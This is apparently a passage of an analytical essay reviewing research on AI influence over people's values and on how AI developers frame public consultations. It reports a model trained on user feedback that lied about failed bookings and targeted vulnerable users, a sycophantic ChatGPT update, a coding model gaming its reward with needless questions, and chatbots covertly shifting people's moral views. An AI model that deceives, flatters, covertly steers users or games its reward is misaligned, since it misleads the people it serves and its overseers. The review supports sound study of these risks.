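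*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of repeated training with small models, now well behind the best. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In one task, a booking tool failed, and users tended to give low ratings to a model that admitted it. The trained model learned to avoid the admission by saying that the booking had succeeded, talking the user out of the trip, or continuing to ask for information as though nothing had gone wrong. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings but steered more users away from them.

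In simulated therapy conversations, even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, the model learned to recognise them from background information and encouraged mainly them. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual rater. A care assistant that knew each panel member's history would not have this difficulty. The experiment involved no real users, so it shows what training on exploitable feedback can produce, but not how often people give such feedback.

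ChatGPT had a related problem the following year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made it validate users' doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened its primary reward signal. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had found the model slightly "off", but the company released it because user tests were favourable. The episode shows that user feedback can distort a widely used model's replies, though it is not direct evidence about the questions a model asks.

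The most direct evidence about questions comes from 2026, when Cursor, a company that makes programming software, retrained its coding model, Composer, on interactions with real users. A summary on daily.dev says that Cursor released a new version every five hours. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but nothing in the reward function discouraged it from asking too many questions.

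Composer's behavior shows that the scoring rule can determine when a deployed system asks, regardless of whether it needs the answer. This isn't the full incentive that Armstrong and colleagues describe, because Composer was not choosing between deciders or trying to get an easier instruction. Composer asked too much because questions were safe, but a care assistant that lost points for every delay might learn to ask too little.

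## Experiments on people questioned or advised by AI systems

An AI system with a reason to prefer one answer can steer people toward it only if its conversations change what people say. Recent experiments suggest that conversations can do this, but the effect depends on the AI's instructions. Some researchers told an AI to change people's minds, some gave it a moral theory to argue from, and some told it to help people think without recommending anything. The experiments also differed in whether they measured people's verdicts on one case, their general preference for rules or outcomes, or the importance they give to different values. A change in one of these need not change the others.

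### An AI told to change people's minds

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot like him. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. The chatbot tried to change the rating for four of the acts, and for the other four it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

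The instructions described the persuading chatbot as a neutral ethics coach and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. If someone had rated an act above 5, the chatbot brought up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the person or the chance to put things right. For ratings below 5, it brought up foreseeable harm and the number of people affected. It had to present these points "through questions and comparisons", so its persuasion was largely emphasis framing conducted through conversation.

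| What the chatbot did | Participants | Rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Talked about something else | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Ratings shifted by a statistically significant amount in both directions just after the persuasive chats, and hardly moved after the unrelated chats. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, although someone can notice such an attempt and still like the chatbot.

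The paper also reports that the effects grew over the two weeks, but its data support this only weakly. The averages moved a little further, but the differences between the second and third ratings could easily be due to chance. The growth looks larger in the paper's standardised effect sizes, where *d* for the stricter view rises from 1.58 to more than 2. But *d* is commonly calculated by dividing each change by the average spread of the ratings, which gives about 0.95 both times.

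Another problem with the two-week result is that some of the apparent lasting effect may be ordinary drift. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle of the scale when people rate the same thing again, and the chatbot always pushed ratings in that direction. To check for this, Teng and colleagues compared the persuaded ratings with control ratings that had started on the same side of the midpoint. The control ratings did not move detectably during the five-minute chats, so drift does not explain the immediate effect. But over the next two weeks, the high control ratings fell while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, which narrowed the gap between them.

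The sample was large enough to detect a big effect but too small to measure one precisely, and the result for stricter views depends on 26 people. The researchers had chosen acts that a pilot group rated near the middle of the scale, so ratings could move in either direction. Firmer convictions might have moved less. The chatbot also had no consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved. The care panel's members have to decide what the assistant should do, and a change in how wrong something seems to them may not change that decision.

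In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 Americans whether the government should spend less or more on defence, on a scale from 1 to 8, before and after a chat with one of three chatbots. One argued for lower spending, one for higher spending, and one was told to stay neutral. Both persuasive chatbots had to appeal to careful use of public money, and the researchers intended all three to give the same facts. Average answers fell by 0.44 points after the chatbot that favoured cuts, rose by 0.18 after the one that favoured increases and fell by 0.25 after the neutral one. Only the chatbot that favoured increases differed clearly from the neutral one. About a third of recruits are missing from the results, mostly because they sent too few messages, lost their connection or did not finish the survey. This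 could distort the comparison if one chatbot discouraged more people than the others.

Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people who disagreed with a chatbot's values moved further away from its position. The results from people who talked to a neutral chatbot make this doubtful. After talking to the chatbot that favoured cuts, 12 of 35 conservatives wanted higher spending, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one. Among liberals, 11% wanted lower spending after hearing the case for an increase, compared with 13% after talking to the neutral chatbot. The care panel should therefore not count on members to resist an assistant whose values differ from their own.

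In a much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots persuaded people most effectively when instructed to pack their messages with information. The more persuasive chatbots could also be less accurate. This makes steering harder to tell apart from informing, because a panel might take a long list of facts as a sign that the questioner is only informing it.

### An AI that argues from a moral theory

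A developer can also influence people's moral views without choosing a conclusion for any particular case. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences.

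The researchers measured participants' own leanings with 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten, the harm led to a better overall result, and in the other ten it did not. A method called process dissociation turns the answers into two scores:

- The outcome score is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the harm does not pay off, minus the share they reject when it does.
- The rule score is the share they reject when the harm does pay off, divided by one minus the outcome score.

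If someone rejects 90% of the acts that don't improve the outcome and 60% of those that do, their outcome score is 0.3 and their rule score is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. The two scores can change separately, so the method can distinguish someone who cares more about rules from someone who only cares less about outcomes.

In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and answered again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again. A second experiment randomly assigned 274 Americans to one of the chatbots or to no chatbot. The table gives each difference as *d*.

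| Comparison | Rule score | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological vs utilitarian chatbot, just after each discussion | 0.90 higher | 0.98 lower |
| Deontological vs utilitarian chatbot, two weeks later | 0.53 higher | 0.73 lower |
| Deontological chatbot vs no chatbot | 0.77 higher | 0.75 lower |
| Utilitarian chatbot vs no chatbot | No clear difference | 0.67 higher |

These are large differences for a single session. After two weeks, the gap in rule scores had shrunk by about two fifths and the gap in outcome scores by about a quarter, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. Both groups answered the same dilemmas three times, so practice alone cannot explain why their final scores differed.

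Participants were retested on the same dilemmas they had discussed with the chatbots, so they may have remembered conclusions about particular cases without becoming more deontological or utilitarian in general. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore also asked participants about 11 public policies that the chatbots had not been set to discuss, including legal euthanasia, mandatory vaccination, government surveillance and restrictions on gun ownership. In their statistical model, the rise in rule scores after talking to the deontological chatbot reduced agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any of them.

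These policy results are less certain than the differences in the table because they estimate how much the chatbot changed policy views *through* the rule score, rather than directly comparing the groups' answers. Random assignment ensures that the chatbot caused the change in scores, but not that this change caused the change in policy views, since some other effect of the conversations could have changed both.

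Lyu and colleagues had predicted that people who think more in terms of rules would hesitate to endorse a change that might do wrong and prefer to leave things as they are. The 11 policies have no common political direction, but the researchers presented all of them as new. If the estimates are right, an assistant that discusses cases in terms of duties might make the care panel more likely to reject any proposal, which would benefit whoever chose the default. The experiment did not test this directly, since it never presented the same policy to some people as a change and to others as the existing rule.

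### An AI told to stay neutral

An assistant that consults a panel would more likely be instructed to help the members think and leave the decision to them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether such help changes people's priorities. Each of the 200 American participants advised three strangers on dilemmas, taken from Reddit, in which personal goals conflicted with obligations to others. One stranger had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. Another wanted to move out of the family home, where he provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

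Participants had no AI help with the first and third dilemmas. For the second, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The AI was instructed to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action, argue for any value or settle the dilemma. Every conversation opened with the same request for the main considerations. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text that restated the facts and considerations already in the dilemma. After writing each piece of advice, everyone filled in a questionnaire about what mattered to them.

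The researchers subtracted the importance each person gave to social values, such as tradition and care for others, from the importance they gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence. Compared with people who read the fixed text, those who talked to an AI moved towards personal values by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, on a questionnaire with a six-point scale (*d* between 0.37 and 0.51). Most of the shift came from people giving more weight to achievement and power, and they did not report caring much less about others.

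The shift had almost disappeared by the time participants had advised on the next dilemma, which took about six minutes. A shift that brief could still affect a panel that votes right after talking to the assistant. But Rahman and colleagues did not score which course of action people recommended, so they do not show that the change in priorities changed anyone's advice. The advice did reuse words and ideas from each person's conversation.

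The cause of the shift is also unclear. The conversations added nearly four minutes to the task and required participants to put their thoughts into words, so longer reflection without an AI might have had the same effect. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models may have passed on the individualistic values that other studies have found in their output. All three models moved people in a similar direction, which fits that explanation, but the researchers did not test whether the AI's messages gave more space to personal goals than to obligations. How much people liked or trusted the AI did not predict how far they moved, so asking panel members whether the assistant seemed fair may not reveal its influence.

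The defence-spending study is only weak evidence that an AI told to stay neutral can change people's preferences, although Rahman and colleagues cite it for that claim in designing their experiment. The fall of 0.25 points in the neutral group was not significant by the strict standard that Wise and colleagues adopted because they ran many tests. A rough calculation from their figures gives a 95% interval from about −0.45 to −0.05, so there may have been a real change. But every participant talked to a chatbot, and people might have revised their answers just because they were asked to reconsider. The "neutral" instructions were also odd, since they told the chatbot to "steer the conversation subtly but remain neutral".

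The control chats in the Hong Kong experiment produced no change, but this does not contradict the finding about thinking partners, because the two experiments tested different things. The Hong Kong control chatbot talked about cats and dogs, so it had no opportunity to emphasise one moral consideration over another, whereas the thinking partner discussed the dilemma itself. People in Hong Kong also rated the same act twice within minutes and could easily repeat their first answer. Rahman and colleagues used new questionnaire items each time and measured priorities among values, which can shift without changing a verdict. They also had almost four times as many participants, so they were more likely to detect a modest effect.

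The unchanged ratings in Hong Kong are therefore no evidence that an AI can discuss a moral case without influencing people. To test this, researchers would have to compare a balanced conversation about the case with the same amount of time spent thinking about it alone.

### Questions without advice

All these chatbots supplied considerations, examples and replies as well as questions, and any of these additions could have changed people's answers. Experiments on questioning itself come mostly from other fields and concern facts or experiences more often than values.

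An early experiment with a language model used the kind of misleading question that psychologists had long studied in police interviews. In 2024, Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a crime. Some then answered questions from a chatbot, including five that assumed something false about the video. They formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the misleading questions in an ordinary survey. But the chatbot also agreed with people's wrong answers, so the difference from the survey may have come from that encouragement rather than from the questions. Researchers can check a memory against a video, but they have no comparable way to show that the care panel has come to value secrecy too highly.

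AI interviewers now choose many of their own questions. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, describe one that scores an interview by the formula

utility = *α* × planned topics covered − *β* × length + *γ* × new themes found.

Every two turns, SparkMe simulates three possible continuations of the interview, using a language model to generate the person's answers. It then favours the line of questioning with the highest expected score. Researchers set the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*, and can use them to make the interviewer stick to its list or look for surprises. This gives them a form of agenda-setting power, even if they never write a question.

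A test interview shows how such planning could supply an interviewee's wording. Another language model played the interviewee, a lawyer who used AI at work. In one simulated continuation, the lawyer spoke of using AI to "stress-test my own assumptions". In the actual interview, SparkMe then asked the lawyer to think of AI as a "stress test", and the lawyer described AI as "a deliberate stress test for my own reasoning". The researchers present the exchange as a successful exploration of a new theme, and it may have been, but a reader of the transcript could easily think the phrase was the lawyer's own. Because the lawyer was a language model, the example does not show that a person would have adopted the phrase as readily.

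Anugraha and colleagues also interviewed 70 people from seven professions about AI at work, half with SparkMe and half with a rival system, MimiTalk. They had another AI model check whether each question was leading, for example by introducing new content, assuming something the person had not said or judging an answer. On a three-point scale where 3 was best, SparkMe's questions averaged 2.96 and MimiTalk's 2.97. Only two questions from SparkMe and three from MimiTalk received the lowest score. But the researchers had merged the top three grades of a five-point scale into one, so the check could miss slightly leading questions.

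The results from human readers were less reassuring. Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research read 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had conducted each interview. They rated SparkMe 3.75 out of 5 and MimiTalk 4.20 for how well each avoided imposing its own assumptions, a difference that could be due to chance. They thought SparkMe was better at following up what people said, but noted that some of its questions were long, had several parts or were heavily framed. Probing more deeply may also give an interviewer more opportunities to lead people's answers.

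Neither check measured whether the questions changed anyone's answers, and neither reveals much about the selection of topics. An assistant could ask the care panel ten neutral questions about the man's symptoms and none about his reasons for wanting secrecy, and a test that grades questions one by one would miss the omission. Anugraha and colleagues also did not compare the AI systems with human interviewers, whom they call the "gold standard", so their study cannot show whether an AI leads people more or less than a person would.

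### Summaries and the missing experiment

Panel members who never talk to an AI may still depend on its summary of the case. Rahman and colleagues gave their comparison group such a summary as a fixed text. That group's priorities also shifted, about a third as far as in the groups that talked to an AI and in a different direction. The summary may have caused this shift, but so may answering a values questionnaire for the second time. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because nobody advised on the second dilemma without AI text. Participants also had the original dilemma on the screen, whereas a panel that received only a summary could not see what the summary left out.

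Summaries can also influence later questions. SparkMe condenses people's answers into notes during the interview and uses the notes to decide what to ask next. Interviewees could check the summaries afterwards, and rated the accuracy of SparkMe's at 4.2 out of 5 and MimiTalk's at 3.5. By then, any misunderstanding could already have affected the rest of the interview. Accuracy ratings also would not show whether a summary's emphasis was one-sided.

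None of these experiments varied only the question an AI asked. With the care panel, researchers could give everyone the same file and have the assistant ask each member one question before the vote, without offering information or replying to the answer. The assistant would ask a randomly chosen half of the members what the man might lose if his secret came out, and the other half what he might lose if his illness went untreated. Any reliable difference between the two groups' votes would come from the question. If some members read the same questions on a printed form, the researchers could also see whether it matters that an AI is asking.

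A further version could test whether an incentive to steer changes how panels vote. Two assistants would choose from the same list of fair questions. One would choose questions to help members reach a considered view, and the other would earn a higher score whenever its panel voted for secrecy. If the second assistant's panels voted for secrecy more often, it would have steered them using only fair questions.

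## AI developers as authors of the questions

Since 2023, AI companies have put value questions to the public by asking people to rank chatbot replies, propose principles, sit for interviews and discuss policy in small groups. In most of these exercises, the company did not test how the design affected the answers. But the published methods show, in most cases, who chose the topics, wrote the options, worded the questions, analysed the answers and decided what to do with them. The company usually did most of this itself, often with help from AI models.

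### Ranking replies that OpenAI selected

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey that compared the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts of the kind a user might type, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking. Participants did not comment on the Spec itself.

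OpenAI selected the prompts, and language models wrote the replies. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoVal*, a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, that the prompts grew out of 12 principles in an early 2025 version of the Spec. The researchers picked principles that people could plausibly see as subjective, such as "Be empathetic" and "Avoid overstepping". Matters that the Spec did not mention, or that OpenAI considered settled, were therefore unlikely to come up. A model listed different views on the ideal answer, and a model then wrote a reply to match each one, so participants could rank only views that a model had listed.

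To compare people's rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same four replies by the Spec's rules. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time, which OpenAI summarized as people largely agreeing with the Spec. The figure doesn't fully support that summary, because it measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that another model might rank the replies differently. It also notes that earlier training on human preference data probably influenced the model's reading, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec.

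A participant who thought all four replies missed the point still had to rank them, and that ranking could match the model's perfectly. The participant could object in the written explanation, but the 80% figure is based only on the rankings. The figure's meaning also depends on how OpenAI measured agreement. If it compared the replies two at a time, random rankings would have agreed with the model half the time.

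OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. In one conversation, the researcher saw that participants would want a reply to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this. The method of analysis therefore affected which proposals reached the reviewers. OpenAI did not check with the participants that the proposals expressed what they had meant.

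OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some for the next version of the Spec, deferred others, and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It had said it was less likely to change rules with more authority over the model, especially top-level ones. People's judgments differed most from the model's on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Reviewers weighed the public's preferences against risks the survey could not reveal, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass manipulation.

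This is a good reason not to copy the rankings straight into the Spec. But the survey's design created part of the problem. OpenAI asked people to judge single replies without weighing wider social effects, then cited the lack of such weighing as a reason for caution about larger changes. OpenAI also acknowledges, as its first listed limitation, that "the prompts we pre-selected for input shaped the feedback."

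OpenAI's staff keep control of the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change and that people from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one of several regular sources of changes. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five core values, including faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The 2025 survey took its prompts from 12 principles in an older version, so its results cannot show whether the public would have chosen those five values.

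### Six supplied criteria and a blank line

The same survey asked people what a good reply should contain. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. Nobody else saw these, so each received only its writer's rating.

A participant who thought of something important therefore had no way to find out whether others agreed. In the full version of the data, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. About 17 people worked on each prompt on average. A supplied criterion that 16 people rate at 8 on average gets a weight of 16, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A written-in criterion that only its author rates, also at 8, gets a weight of 8. The supplied criterion gets twice the weight partly because OpenAI showed it to everyone.

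The shorter version, CoVal-core, may favour the written-in criteria instead. After a model merges similar criteria and adjusts their scores, it keeps up to four compatible ones with the highest average ratings. A written-in criterion rated only by its author, who gives it a 10, averages 10, while a supplied criterion that divides 16 people may average only 3. How often this happens depends on the adjustment, but the same person's idea could have quite different influence in the two versions.

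Choosing compatible criteria also means favoring some people's preferences over others'. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some people wanted the reply to stick to the advantages and avoid moral commentary unless the user asked for it. Others wanted it to point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. The core version requires a neutral tone but also a mention of how polygyny affects gender equality, and it drops the request to stick to the advantages. Language models helped make such selections, with human review.

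Hitzig and colleagues concede that the supplied criteria "may anchor responses" or miss concerns that matter to participants. The researchers could have measured this by asking some people to write their own criteria before seeing any others. Instead, they tested whether the criteria predict people's preferences. In a second study with 982 participants and 140 of the prompts, people preferred the higher-scoring reply in a little over 60% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the scores matched the order of about three pairs in four. The criteria therefore capture something people care about, but another six criteria might have predicted rankings equally well and suggested different values.

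### Principles written by the public

In its 2023 Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic gave participants more control over the options. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes how Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project gathered 1,000 people to draft a public version of the constitution, the list of principles that the company uses to train its models. The participants were roughly representative of the US public, and they both proposed and evaluated principles, according to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025).

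The public wrote the principles, but Anthropic removed those it judged to be duplicates and slightly reworded the list before training a research model on it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. But Anthropic decided how much of the result to use, and Ovadya and colleagues found only one of the public's clauses in the training of a model that the company released.

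### What a follow-up question can change

In its later work, Anthropic has mostly asked people about their hopes and fears. Its *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, draws on interviews that Anthropic's model Claude conducted with 80,508 of its users in 159 countries. Anthropic fixed the main questions, and Claude adapted the follow-ups to each person's answers.

The interview began with questions about people's hopes, including what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Many talked about productivity at first, but when Claude asked what this would make possible for them, their answers shifted towards life outside work. Someone who had wanted AI to handle e-mail turned out to want more time with family. In the final results, 19% mainly wanted to do better work, 11% wanted free time and 10% wanted financial independence.

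The follow-up may have brought out what people cared about most. But almost any sensible answer to the question of what a wish would make possible will be something other than the original wish. If the interviewer had asked which parts of their work people would hate to lose, more of them might have returned to the satisfaction of doing a job well. Anthropic's conclusion that most people's visions come down to living better, and not simply working faster, depends partly on where the interviewer stopped asking.

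Claude also classified the answers, assigning each person one main hope but every concern they mentioned, an average of 2.3. The most common concern, that AI is unreliable, therefore reached 27%, while the most common hope reached 19%. These figures do not show that worries were more widespread than hopes, because Claude did not count a second or third hope.

The question about concerns came later and was tied to what people had already said. It asked whether AI could be developed in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Anthropic accepts that this order may have led people to dwell on the positive and on tensions between hopes and fears. It also notes that all the respondents were active users who had found Claude worth using. Both points are reasons for caution about its finding that 67% of people view AI positively.

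Anthropic nevertheless defends one of its main findings, that people who hold a hope often hold the matching fear. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic argues that if the structure of the interview had caused this, the link would have been about equally strong for every topic and group. Instead, the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 3.0. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the same question can affect answers on some topics more than others. Just after praising an AI tool, people may think of the dangers more easily if it is a comforting chatbot than if it helps someone start a business.

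A second argument is more convincing. The question was what might prevent people's visions from coming true, but many who hoped for emotional support worried instead about what would happen if they got it. The wording is unlikely to have produced that worry, because it directed people toward obstacles. Neither argument applies to the shift from productivity to family life, which followed directly from what Claude asked.

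### Three hopes and twenty fears

Anthropic (2026) reports the first Public Record survey, in which the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in late 2025. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. They also marked each possible harm that concerned them on a list of 20 and rated how worried they were.

| | Hopes | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Items on the list | 17 | 20 |
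| What people could choose | Three | As many as they liked |
| What counted | A place in the top three | At least "somewhat worried" |
| Most common answer | Curing diseases, 48% | Job loss, 64% |

Because respondents could choose only three of the 17 hopes, the average hope cannot score above 18%, while the average harm could score 100%. Anthropic states that the two sets of numbers are not comparable, but lists the 48% and the 64% one after the other in its main findings. A reader who stops there could easily conclude that Americans fear job loss more than they hope for cures, which the survey does not show.

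The format may also explain part of a difference between Anthropic's two studies. In the interviews, where people had to raise concerns themselves, 22% mentioned jobs and the economy. In the survey, where job loss was on the list, 64% said it worried them. People who agree that a listed item worries them might not have mentioned it unprompted. But the interviews covered Claude users around the world and the survey covered Americans in general, so attributing the whole gap to the format would require further evidence.

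Limiting people to three answers can make support for a policy look small. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI is developed in humanity's interest, only 27% of respondents put slowing AI development for safety among their top three answers, and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In another poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The polls differed in wording and timing, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the three-answer limit. But people can favour a pause and still think that three other measures matter more, so a company that reported only the 27% would mislead readers about how many people would accept a pause.

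### Forums with briefing materials

Surveys collect quick reactions from people who may know little about the subject. In Deliberative Polling, a method used by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants receive briefing materials, question experts and discuss proposals in small groups. In November 2025, the lab used it in a forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part as industry partners.

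The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* announced that the forum would gather feedback on questions the AI industry was considering. In Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions are how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that people will use agents. The Stanford announcement also listed benefits to the companies, including better product-market fit and greater user trust.

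Outside groups vetted the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions among the reviewers, some of whom also answered participants' questions as experts. Stanford's announcement of the results does not say who wrote the proposals. A check for balance may not reveal that a proposal is missing.

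Participants were cautious about using agents for medical and financial tasks, but became more open to it if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. This finding helps designers choose safeguards, but it is weaker evidence of how many people would have kept agents out of medicine altogether if the discussion had started with that option.

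Besides vetting materials, the Collective Intelligence Project advised the companies and supplied findings from its own survey of more than a thousand people. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes situations, even if this makes them slower. The forum reached a similar result, but the agreement is weaker evidence because the earlier survey fed into the forum and may have influenced what participants read or discussed.

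Meta has also run its own forums with Stanford. The question at one was how agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users", which assumes that they should. Participants in another considered AI wearables such as smart glasses, including the tradeoffs of sharing data and who should decide where people may use the glasses (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Meta thus put a question about authority on the agenda, but it concerned the use of a product, not whether Meta should make it.

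### Agents that speak for the public

In a November 2026 Google DeepMind study, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested whether AI agents could take part in policy discussions on people's behalf. They asked 746 Americans to help divide budgets among priorities for AI safety. Each participant went through three procedures in random order. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a discussion among agents. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone. The study did not set any company's policy.

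The researchers fixed four priorities for each topic. For privacy, they were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data. The four budget shares had to add up to 100%, so nobody could vote to leave money unspent or fund a fifth priority. The team had chosen this format to create disagreement. In earlier trials, agents representing simulated people had drafted policies in ordinary language, and all the discussions ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. A company could therefore have announced either consensus or conflict, depending on which format's results it reported.

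In almost 6,000 discussions among agents representing simulated people, the final budget was closer to a person's wishes when their agent wrote longer messages, was less cooperative or spoke later. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on the other four models tested, and agents based on Mistral Large had less. An organiser who assigns the models or the speaking order could therefore favour some people without changing the question. Among real participants, 80% were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

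People rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they took part themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 when a single model decided. Anthis and colleagues report that representation by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the other two procedures. That figure matches the results of one questionnaire, but the agents closed only a little over half the gap on the ten-point scale and about 40% on ratings given during the discussions. On all three measures, agents did better than the single model and worse than direct participation, but how close they seem to come to replacing direct participation depends on the measure. Each direct discussion included only one human, so the results don't show how agents compare with people debating one another.

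### Advice on questions the company chose

In a speech published as *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext welcomed public deliberation by AI laboratories but objected that the laboratories still set the agenda, that key questions are often left out, and that the public's answers bind no one. She also criticised digital-only formats, narrow samples and the exclusion of people who know little about AI. She asked whether exercises commissioned by the organisations they are meant to govern could ever provide real oversight, or whether they mainly serve to seek legitimacy.

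The evidence supports Chwalisz's first two points better than the suspicion about motives. OpenAI chose the prompts for its survey and reviewed the proposals itself, whatever its reasons. She describes the experiments as building blocks, so she sees some value in them.

Austin's criticism concerns decisions that never reach the public. She describes executives and officials meeting in private in September 2026 to agree on voluntary self-regulation, and a safety body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up and funding themselves. Compared with such decisions, the tone of a chatbot's reply looks like one of Bachrach and Baratz's "safe" issues. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes letting a citizens' assembly, independent of the laboratories and national governments, decide the pace of development.

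Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels are a scale from L0 to L5 for judging how much power an organisation has handed over. The last column of the table follows from their definitions of the levels.

| Level | What the public process does | What the company still controls |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Every decision |
| L1 | Gives advice | Whether to ask, what to ask and how to read the answer |
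| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect by default | Whether to ask, and a veto under rules set in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision, if it is feasible | Whether to ask, and the limits of the question |
| L4 | Starts automatically under set conditions and binds the company | The conditions and the subject area, set in advance |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | Matters outside the subject area |

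By these definitions, OpenAI's survey is at L1. The company decided to hold it, chose the subject and interpreted the results. Collective Constitutional AI also fits L1 because it informed Anthropic's training decisions without binding the company, although its participants had much more freedom to write the options. The level therefore measures the public's power over the final decision better than it measures who wrote the options.

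The scale also shows why a binding vote would not fully answer Chwalisz's criticism. At L3, the company behind the care assistant might have to obey a panel that votes on when the assistant should call a doctor, but the company could still avoid asking whether the assistant should monitor the man's health at all. A company loses much of this power to withhold questions only at L4, when events such as the release of a new model can trigger a vote, though somebody still has to define which events do so.

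A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding vote may commit the organisation to a bad decision if participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or if outsiders can manipulate the process. They therefore assess the quality of a process separately from its power. Their criteria include whether participants deliberate, whether the public can understand how the group reached its decision and whether the organisation can carry it out.

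### The developers' case

Developers can argue that somebody has to choose the questions. Few people would read the whole Model Spec, and those who did would not be typical. Concrete replies are easier to judge than abstract principles, and OpenAI's participants explained their choices in their own words. Anthropic's interviewees could raise any hope or concern. These methods let people say things the companies had not expected, even if the companies decided what to do with them.

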